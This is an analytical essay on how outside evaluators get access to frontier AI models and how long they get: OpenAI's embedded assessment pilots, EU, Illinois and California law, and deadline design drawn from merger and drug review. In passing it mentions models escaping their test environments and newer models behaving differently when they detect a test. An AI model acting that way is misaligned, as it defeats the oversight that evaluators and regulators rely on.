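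METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards for its outputs). METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

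**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. The period is nominally 30 business days but includes the year-end holidays. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace. The two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

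**Goodfire** analyses the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for this work. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work. Goodfire might not count as a third party under the stricter definition that Bommasani and colleagues use.

Nearly twelve weeks passed between Altman's pledge and the start of Transluce's pilot. Some of that time was probably unavoidable, since the parties were negotiating an unfamiliar arrangement. But the gap was nearly three times as long as a full evaluation of 20 business days, and none of it counts toward an evaluation window.

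Several researchers objected that the assessors' access was far from an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because he thinks they have credible partners and valuable questions, but he also thinks they fall short of what Altman promised. His assessment seems right. The risk of delay depends mainly on how many decisions the assessors must wait for during their limited time.

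### Redactions, attestation and time limits

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens its intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

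The first of two further terms on what Apollo can publish concerns redactions. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. In Apollo's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI has a right to ask for redactions, but some press accounts say it can make them itself. If OpenAI can only ask, a slow reply from it matters less, because Apollo could eventually publish without one.

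The second term is attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI confirming something Apollo learned in conversation with an employee. Apollo cannot publish such information unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A good reason for this rule is that an engineer may misremember or may know only part of the story, and a report that relied on informal conversations would be easy to attack. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

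This works better when OpenAI refuses a request than when it doesn't answer. In a hypothetical case, an engineer tells Apollo in the fifteenth week that a monitoring system was switched off for part of a training run, and Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI refuses the next day, Apollo can report the refusal. But if OpenAI is still considering the request when the four months end, Apollo cannot publish the engineer's information and has no refusal to report. Apollo could probably mention the open request under its general right to describe the limits of its work, but readers could not tell whether OpenAI was checking the facts or waiting for the assessors to leave.

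Apollo's summary of the disclosure terms gives no deadline for OpenAI to answer a request for attestation or to request redactions. The full agreement may set one, since OpenAI lists disclosure periods among its protocols for the assessments. Without a published deadline, outsiders cannot tell when a reply is late.

Transluce's announcement is more detailed but also sets no time limit for OpenAI's replies. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly. The pilot has 30 business days, so a dispute that spent five days with the contact and five with the executives would take a third of it.

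Transluce has two protections against that. It will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. The committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety work, will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, so it need not wait for a long argument over redactions to end. The public has less protection. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so OpenAI can keep those results private without delaying anything.

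These terms are an improvement on some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. A right to approve a whole post lets a developer hold back every finding in it, while a redaction request affects only the passages it covers. METR did get valuable access, including a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. SecureBio also sends developers its reports in advance so that they can identify confidential business information, but gives them no authority to conceal unfavourable results. Its published practices don't set a deadline for the developer's review either.

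### The dispute over Apollo's scope

OpenAI's pilot with Apollo was in public dispute within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said in early December that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale expected Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

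Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators have access to the company's largest training run, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during ongoing talks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

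The two accounts can both be accurate about the access, since a single reinforcement learning run can be the largest OpenAI has ever done and still be one part of one model's training. The disagreement is over whether access to that run is enough to answer Apollo's four questions, two of which concern evaluations and internal use. Any time Apollo spends negotiating wider access with OpenAI will come out of its four months, unless the parties extend the pilot.

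Outsiders cannot yet judge who is responsible for any lost time. Infobae reports that neither company has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. OpenAI also has not said which part of Meinke's statement it considers inaccurate. A dated list of Apollo's requests and OpenAI's answers would settle much of the argument.

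## What current law requires and allows

Apollo and Transluce have only the access that OpenAI agreed to give them. A law can require more than a developer would agree to, and the European Union, Illinois and California now have laws on outside evaluation or auditing. Five questions help compare how these laws deal with delay: whether each requires an outside evaluation, who sets the timing, what access the developer owes, what can happen to a late developer, and what can happen to a late evaluator. Of these laws, only the EU's lets an authority set a deadline for a developer to give access to its model. None of them penalizes an evaluator for finishing late.

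### European Union: is an outside evaluation required?

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. These developers must evaluate their models, run adversarial tests (organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse a model), reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

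It is less clear whether someone outside the company must do the testing. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said the Act requires the use of external experts for very capable models. But Arab48's summary of the duties lists evaluations and adversarial tests without requiring an outsider to run them. A developer that used only its own staff would therefore have an argument against a fine. The Code of Practice, which contains the 20-business-day provision, is voluntary.

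The Commission can also arrange an evaluation itself. The European Commission's text of *Article 92*, as amended to July 2026, gives this power to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. After consulting a board of member states' representatives, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance when the documents and information obtained under Article 91 are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It does not have to order an evaluation in either situation, and developers can put a model on sale without waiting for one.

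These powers may not apply in the weeks before a launch, when most of the short evaluation windows occurred. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official has said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless the model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Some lawyers also think the Act covers only models already on the market.

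Virkkunen, by contrast, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Commission's procedural rules also let it order a developer, in an emergency, not to make a model available. This suggests that the Commission can act before launch, although the wording could refer only to stopping further sales. Until a court settles the point, a developer that gives its evaluator five days before a launch probably faces less risk of Commission action than one that stalls an evaluation of a model already on sale.

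### Access by a set date

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedural rules. When the European Commission demands access to a model, Article 2 requires its decision to specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and a time limit. The decision may also set minimum standards for performance, latency (response time) and throughput (how much work the model can handle in a given time).

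Those minimum standards could stop a developer from using up the evaluation window with very low rate limits. If a decision required access at a rate of at least 100 requests a minute, for example, the developer could not cap the connection at 10, and the Commission would not have to argue later about whether the login had been usable.

The access may include source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, which is much more than OpenAI's embedded assessors received. The developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do.

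Article 2 requires the developer to give access "without undue delay and within the time limit". These look like two separate duties. Suppose the Commission allows ten working days, and the developer has a working login ready on the second day but hands it over on the tenth. The developer has met the time limit but arguably broken the duty to avoid undue delay. The Commission would struggle to prove this, because only the developer knows when the login was ready. The Commission will probably have to rely mainly on the time limit to prevent delay, so it has good reason to set a short one.

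The regulation doesn't fix the number of days. Article 13 requires the Commission to consider the facts, the interests of everyone concerned, the right to be heard and the need for speed. The Commission can therefore control when an evaluation starts, but no article sets a minimum or maximum length for it, so the public has no assurance about when it will end.

### Extensions and late documents

Under Article 12, a time limit starts on the working day after the event that triggers it, so if a demand arrives on a Friday, the time limit normally starts on Monday. A developer that needs longer must make a reasoned request before the time limit expires. The Commission may then grant an extension, after checking whether the developer has substantiated its request and whether the extra time could harm the investigation. This rule is sensible for honest difficulties because it requires a developer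 to explain a problem while the Commission can still do something about it.

Under Article 14, a document sent digitally counts as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement. A developer that uploads a file late on the last day may therefore miss the deadline if the acknowledgement goes out the next morning. Read literally, the rule applies even when the Commission is responsible for the delay. A court would probably be reluctant to uphold a fine on that basis, but a careful developer will send its documents a few days early.

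A developer cannot meet a deadline by sending a file that is unusable, contains malware or carries a signature that the Commission cannot verify, because such a file does not count as received. The Commission must promptly tell the sender about the fault and allow a reasonable time to fix it, so a corrupted file could still give a developer extra days. These rules fit documents better than models. If a login keeps failing, the Commission would do better to rely on the ban on constraints in Article 2.

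Under Article 9, once the Commission has opened proceedings, it can set a deadline for a company to identify its business secrets, justify each claim and supply a version that others may see. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Apollo's published terms with OpenAI, by contrast, set no deadline for OpenAI to request redactions. The EU rule does not apply to private agreements like this one, but the parties could copy it.

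### What the Commission can do to a late developer

Article 92 requires the Commission to state the fines for failing to provide access in every request for it. The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. On the illustrative figures, the maximum for the developer in the running case would be about $1.1 billion, or nearly 110 days of profit from the new model. The Commission can impose a smaller fine, and the AI Act gives no clear basis for a penalty that grows with each day of delay.

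Before it can fine a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and, under Article 7, allow at least 21 calendar days for written observations. The observations may run to 50 pages, not counting annexes, and the Commission may ignore any that arrive late. The developer can also ask to see the Commission's file. These safeguards postpone the fine but don't suspend the duty to give access, so a developer that withholds access while it prepares its defence prolongs the infringement.

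A developer also cannot easily escape a fine by waiting for the Commission's deadline to pass. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and if the conduct is continuing, that period begins only when it stops. A request for information or access restarts the period. The total cannot exceed ten years, except while a case is before the EU's Court of Justice.

Fines come too late to protect people from a dangerous model already in use, so the power to order interim measures may matter more. Under Article 5, the Commission can order temporary measures before it opens proceedings, which may include keeping the model off the market. It must have prima facie (first-impression) evidence of an infringement, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. The 21-day minimum for observations applies to findings that may lead to a fine, and the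 regulation does not extend it to interim measures.

A missed access deadline could supply the evidence of an infringement, but it would not by itself show a risk of serious damage. The Commission may need the evaluation to find out whether that risk exists, so a developer could deny access and then argue that nobody has shown its model to be dangerous. To show that risk without the evaluation, the Commission would need other evidence, such as incident reports, the developer's own test results or an alert from the scientific panel.

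Article 93 of the AI Act covers corrective measures. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan notes, and can make a developer's commitments binding. It can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks those commitments or if the decision to close the case relied on incomplete or misleading information. A developer therefore gains little security from promising access by a certain date and then failing to provide it.

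### What the Commission can do to a late expert

The Commission has much less power over its own experts. Article 3 of the implementing regulation lists three grounds for ending an appointment: a change that casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, a failure to protect confidential information, and clear proof from the developer that the expert does not meet the AI Act's criteria. Lateness is not on the list, and the fines in Article 101 apply to developers.

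The Commission may still be able to deal with a slow expert through a contract that sets a due date and pays only when the work arrives. Such terms would suit ordinary public procurement, which is one of the ways it may appoint experts. But the regulation doesn't require them, and a dismissed expert could argue that the three listed grounds for dismissal are the only ones. An evaluation of a model already on sale can therefore run late without anyone breaking a rule.

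Replacing the expert could also be hard, because the rule that protects experts' independence shrinks an already small field. The Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had over at least the past 12 months with the developer under evaluation or any other developer. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert, but Apollo and the other groups with embedded assessments at OpenAI would probably have to explain those agreements even if the Commission wanted them to evaluate a Google model.

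The Commission can prepare to replace an expert by drawing up a standing list, from which it may appoint someone without a new selection procedure. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly. Either method would be faster than a new call for applicants, provided that the Commission had drawn up the list before it needed a replacement.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

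The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday.

Some of the requests were about safety and security, including independent external evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Every request under Article 91 must include a deadline for the reply and a warning of possible fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

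The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may matter if a company does not answer. According to Mondaq, a company has no duty to answer a simple request about an AI system, as opposed to the general-purpose model beneath it, but the Commission can fine the company for a misleading reply. It is unclear whether the same rule applies to model developers, whose requests come under a different article. The largest developers replied in this round, so the question did not arise for them.

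In October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. Arab48 reported that, according to Virkkunen, the Commission was drawing on advice from its panel of 60 scientists and giving companies guidance on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes. Such guidance could help the Commission show that a five-day test was too short, but unlike a statutory minimum, it would not bind developers.

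In the latest known step, on 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about models that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. According to ECO, Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had been filing incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press.

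Both rounds of the Commission's requests asked for information, and neither is known to have included a demand for access to a model. Punto Informatico called the requests an investigation, but Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible. Nobody yet knows how short a time limit the Commission would set for access, or how a developer would respond to one.

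### Illinois

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, though another law firm, Latham & Watkins, gives 7 July. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later.

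Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to have an independent third party audit its compliance with the Act's safety section every year. That section requires a developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor therefore does not have to test any particular model. A developer could complete its audit in March and release a new model in April that no outsider had seen.

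The Act addresses third-party evaluations in two places. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and when the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved. Neither rule sets a minimum testing time. But if a developer promised evaluators 20 business days in its framework and then gave them five, the state could penalise it for failing to follow that framework. This also gives developers a reason to leave such promises out.

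The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, require the auditor to read materials at the developer's premises, and impose confidentiality terms. These precautions are reasonable for trade secrets, but a developer can also use them to stall, as it can with the security checks before an evaluation. The Act sets no deadline for access to begin.

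The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor's report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Because the 30 days start only when the report arrives, a slow audit delays publication without breaking this rule. A developer that hires an auditor in March 2028 and receives the report in February 2029 can publish in March 2029 and still meet the 30-day rule. The developer might face a claim that it failed to have an audit performed in 2028, but the Act requires it to "annually retain" an auditor and does not clearly require the audit to be finished within the year.

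The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for it. In the running case, which uses illustrative figures, $1 million is less than two and a half hours of profit from the new model. Skipping the audit for three years in a row would cost the developer at most $7 million for breaching the audit duty, which is less than one day's profit. The state could seek further penalties for other breaches, such as publishing a false statement.

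The penalty section doesn't make each day of lateness a separate violation. Elsewhere in the same Act, a developer that fails to file a required disclosure statement or correct false information in it can owe $1,000 a day. Because the Illinois General Assembly set a daily penalty there but not for audits, a court would probably treat a late audit as one violation, however late it was.

The penalty section doesn't list refusing the auditor access as a separate violation. The attorney general could argue that a developer that blocks its auditor has failed to have the required audit performed. That argument is strong if the auditor never finishes, but much weaker if the developer eventually releases the documents and the report arrives months late.

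Auditors face no penalty, because the section applies only to large developers. A developer can protect itself with a contract term that reduces the auditor's payment for lateness. The Act bars it from tying payment to the audit's results, but a deduction for lateness would not depend on them. A developer content with a slow audit has no reason to ask for such a term.

From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file, which covers matters such as its ownership and contact details. Illinois has no comparable requirement that the developer wait for an auditor or evaluator.

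### California

California signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate the people who audit AI. Neither law requires a developer to hire one.

SB 813 creates a public designation for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. The signed text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) expressly lets developers build and release models without an audit. It sets no testing time and gives auditors no right of access.

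The law does offer developers some benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a standard the agency has identified is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The agency must consider existing standards, including those auditors have published, when it draws up its criteria. If it adopted one like AEF-1, a developer with a substantially novel system would have a legal reason to allow 20 business days. The benefit would be small for a developer that did not expect to be sued.

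The agency's procedures for suspending a designated organisation must cover six matters, including poor competence, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity and failure to follow appropriate standards. Lateness is not one of the six, but the list isn't exhaustive, so the agency could add it. The agency could also treat repeated lateness as a sign of poor competence.

The other law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A pre-launch test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks would probably fall outside that definition, so a group like METR might not need to register to run one.

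Under AB 1405, a registered auditor must give the audited company a signed and dated report that describes the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access the auditor received. This rule is valuable because an auditor that received documents too late to study them would have to say so. But AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish the report, so outsiders could remain as poorly informed about short audits as they are now about short evaluations.

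AB 1405 sets no deadline for the report and no fine for lateness. If a registered auditor breaks the law's rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general, after written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. Removal would be a serious sanction because the auditor could no longer sell covered audits. Professional boards investigate licensed accountants in good standing through a separate process.

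An auditor that is only late has probably broken none of these rules, unless the industry standards it must follow cover timing. The agency can add a timing rule without new legislation, because it may adopt regulations and further professional standards. It has until 2029, when registration becomes compulsory, to do so. Auditors must also keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years, which could help an investigator work out why an audit ran late.

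### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like California's existing frontier AI law, it imposes transparency, safety and reporting duties on large developers, but it does not require an outside audit. Illinois does require one, a duty with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Because New York does not require an evaluation, neither developers nor evaluators have a statutory deadline for completing one.

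The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments such as September's White House accord, which nobody can enforce in court. That month, McNerney said Washington was "unable or unwilling" to take the lead on assessing AI's safety risks. A bill in Congress gives evaluators no right of access unless it becomes law.

Illinois lets a developer choose to follow a federal audit law instead of the state's audit requirements. The federal law must require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and it must meet the state's other conditions. The accord would probably not qualify, because it does not legally require anything.

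More state rules may follow. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". Lawmakers who want to prevent delay would need to set deadlines for the audits they require, since Illinois requires an audit but sets no date by which it must end.

### The gaps in each law

The table describes the laws as they stood in late 2026, including duties that had not yet taken effect.

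| Law | Outside evaluation required? | Who sets the time | Access owed | Late developer | Late evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Regulation 2026/1755 | Disputed for developers; the Commission may order its own | The Commission sets the access deadline; no fixed length for the evaluation | Whatever the evaluation needs, up to employee-level access | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher; interim measures if urgent | No fine; lateness is not a listed ground for ending an appointment |
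| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit from 2028; no model test | No deadline for access or the audit report; publication within 30 days of receipt | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation; no daily penalty for a late audit | Nothing |
| California SB 813 | No | Nobody | None | Nothing | Lateness not listed as a reason for suspension; the agency could add it |
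| California AB 1405 | No; regulates auditors only | Nobody | None, but the auditor must report gaps in access | Nothing | Removal from the registry for breaking the law's rules, which include no deadline |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Nobody | None | No evaluation deadline to enforce | Nothing |
| Federal accord | Voluntary external auditor | The companies and their auditors | Whatever the companies agree to | Nothing enforceable | Nothing enforceable |

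## Setting the deadline

None of these laws fixes how long an outside evaluation must last, so anyone drafting a contract or a new regulation has to decide that. The drafter must also decide what starts the clock, what suspends it, who may extend it, and what happens when it runs out. These decisions depend on each other. For example, a period of twenty business days offers little protection if the clock starts before the evaluator can log in.

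### What starts the clock

The simplest trigger is a calendar date. A contract might set testing for Monday 1 June to Friday 26 June, which is 20 business days. Both sides can plan around those dates, and nobody can dispute when the period began. But the evaluator loses a day of testing for each business day the developer is late. If usable access arrives on 22 June, five business days remain.

The testing period could instead start when the developer gives notice that the model is ready. The end date then moves with the start date, so late notice no longer shortens the test. A developer can abuse this by giving notice too early, so that testing days are lost while the login fails or the version of the model without refusals is missing.

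Under EU merger law, companies must notify the European Commission of large mergers before carrying them out. The law deals with premature notices by starting the review period on the working day after the Commission receives complete information, according to the text of the rules published by Better Regulation. Ormosi (2009), in *Are all mergers equally delay-averse?*, describes how this affected the French telecoms company SFR's purchase of part of Tele2. The Commission received the notification on 28 November 2006 and declared it incomplete. The companies took nearly two months to resubmit it, the review began in late February, and the Commission cleared the deal almost ten months after it was announced.

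The Commission lost no review time in that case because SFR could not complete the purchase without clearance. But a developer whose model is already on sale could leave its notice incomplete indefinitely. A completeness rule therefore needs a separate deadline for the developer to supply everything.

The third possible trigger is the evaluator's confirmation that its access is usable. This best fits the purpose of the window, but under a release gate it lets the evaluator threaten to delay the release by withholding confirmation until it gets something extra.

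A checklist that both parties sign beforehand removes most of that power. It would name the model version, the request rate, the tools and the safeguards that the evaluator can switch off. The performance and throughput standards that the Commission can put in its access decisions would also be good entries. The evaluator would have two business days to test the connection and either confirm it or name a missing item, and silence would count as confirmation. The safest trigger is probably this confirmation together with a fixed date for opening access, because the developer would gain little from a late or broken login and the evaluator could not invent new requirements.

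### How long it runs

A single final deadline lets the parties divide the time as they like. That suits an evaluation whose early results change the plan, but it hides delays until the end. Suppose the developer takes four days to answer a question in the first week, and the evaluator later spends six days on a draft that should have taken three. The missed deadline shows only that the report is late, not how much of the delay each party caused. If each stage has its own deadline, a delay is noticed within days and can be attributed to one party.

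Stage deadlines also have drawbacks. Each one gives the parties something else to argue about, and a rigid timetable could make an evaluator stop a test that has just produced an alarming result. One deadline for each handoff between the parties is probably enough.

Merger reviews by the European Commission show that a deadline for one stage of a process can change behaviour if missing it has a consequence. Companies have 20 working days after notifying the Commission of a merger to offer remedies, such as selling part of the business. If they miss that deadline and the merger would harm competition, they face a second, much longer investigation. Ormosi considers this a rather strong incentive to have an offer ready from the start. The second investigation normally lasts up to 90 working days, or 105 if the companies make an offer after day 55.

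An evaluation contract could copy that last rule. If the developer replaced the model after day 10, the evaluator would automatically get five more business days. Under a gate, the developer would then replace the model only if the new version was worth the wait.

The drafter also has to choose between a fixed evaluation length and one that depends on how novel the model is. A fixed 20 business days is hard to manipulate, but it is longer than a minor update needs and may be too short for a model with new abilities. A sliding scale corrects this but lets the parties dispute how novel a model is. Under a gate, a developer that gets its model classed as an update, with an evaluation of 10 business days, can launch 14 calendar days earlier. On the illustrative figures, that is worth $140 million, so developers are likely to seek that classification.

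Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, argued for longer EU evaluations on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The draft let the Commission decide how long each evaluation would last. Uuk wanted the length to match the model's complexity and risk, with more time for models that pose systemic risks or when the Commission's experts ask for it. He also wanted the Commission to be able to extend an evaluation at any stage. He cited a view widely shared among evaluators that thoroughness depends closely on the length of access, and added that evaluators need time to design methods that account for newer models, which may behave differently when they detect a test. The final regulation includes no such rule on evaluation length.

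Uuk is right that difficult models need more time, but an expert who can get more time by asking controls how long the developer waits. If the model is already on sale, customers also keep using it during the longer evaluation, so the experts would have to report serious findings as they arose.

A drafter could make the full 20 days the default and let the developer apply for a shorter period before announcing a launch date. To qualify, the developer would have to show that the model has no new tools, took little more computing power to train than its predecessor and scores about the same on automated tests. An evaluator can check the scores in a few days.

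### Do deadlines cause rushed work?

The best-known evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1992, drug companies have paid the agency fees in return for faster reviews. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes a review clock that starts when a company submits its application. The FDA had 12 months to review a standard drug (10 after 1997) and six months for a priority drug. The agency had to meet the deadline for 90% of drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

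In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. Severe problems, defined as a "black box" warning (the FDA's strongest) or the drug leaving the market, affected 14% of drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of the others.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In July, Carpenter published a correction. The corrected rates for approvals between 1993 and 2005 were 15% of 88 drugs near the deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He admitted missing four or five black box warnings and said the FDA's own records had missed many more. The corrected rates amount to about 13 drugs in the first group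 and 11 in the second, so a few errors could change the result considerably.

The 2012 study used more data, covering 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Carpenter and colleagues first estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in each month. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the deadlines existed, it was lower in the sixth month than in the fourth. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when Congress shortened the deadline. That shift is strong evidence that the deadline caused the bunching.

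The evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs from the deadline years, Carpenter and colleagues found that those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written the agency's published reply in 2008, so both sides were defending earlier work.

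People also rush to meet deadlines nobody has imposed. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, including deaths. This too is a correlation, but it suggests that abolishing formal deadlines would not end the rush. According to a Cato Institute brief of the same title, the researchers propose spreading approvals more evenly, or holding back some of the drugs approved in busy periods for a second review.

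AI evaluators, like drug reviewers, will probably tend to finish on the last permitted day, and drafting will take time from testing if both share one deadline. It therefore makes sense to set a separate end date for testing and to avoid due dates just before a holiday. The drug safety figures do not apply to AI evaluations, because they are disputed and describe reviews that take months. The FDA also decides whether a drug may be sold, while most AI evaluators only report what they find.

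### What suspends it

A stop-the-clock rule suspends a deadline while a party owes information or access, so a developer can't use up the evaluation window by answering slowly. Each day of delay by the developer moves the end date back by a day. This loses the developer sales if the model can't be released until the evaluation ends, but if the model is already on sale, a developer that fears the findings will welcome the extra time.

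EU merger reviews show how such a rule works over decades. The Commission may "exceptionally" suspend its deadline when one of the merging companies is responsible for missing information, and the rules don't limit how long the suspension can last. Ormosi studied 198 mergers from 1999 to 2008 in which the Commission had intervened. The Commission had suspended the deadline in 39 of them, for an average of 46 working days. The median was 32, longer than the 25 working days of an ordinary first-phase review.

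The exception later became routine. Muhamedrahimov and Tuffin (2021), in *Analysing EC Merger Decisions*, found that the Commission paused 17% of its second-phase investigations from 2005 to 2009, 50% from 2010 to 2014 and 60% from 2015 to 2019. In 2025, it paused every second-phase review it opened or concluded, according to A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane?*. Some pauses are very long. The Commission's review of a merger between the shipbuilders Hyundai and Daewoo had been on hold for more than 200 working days when JD Supra (2021) reported on it.

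It is unclear how much of this was deliberate. Ormosi argues that some companies withhold information on purpose, to gain time to prepare a remedy and avoid the second phase, while others are negligent. Suspensions averaged 55 working days in the first phase and 37 in the second, which fits his account of deliberate delay, but he inferred the motive from the pattern. He thinks deliberate suspensions may benefit society, presumably because a good early remedy avoids a long investigation. The rise since then may partly reflect harder cases. Muhamedrahimov and Tuffin note that second-phase decisions grew from about 50 pages in the early 2000s to about 250.

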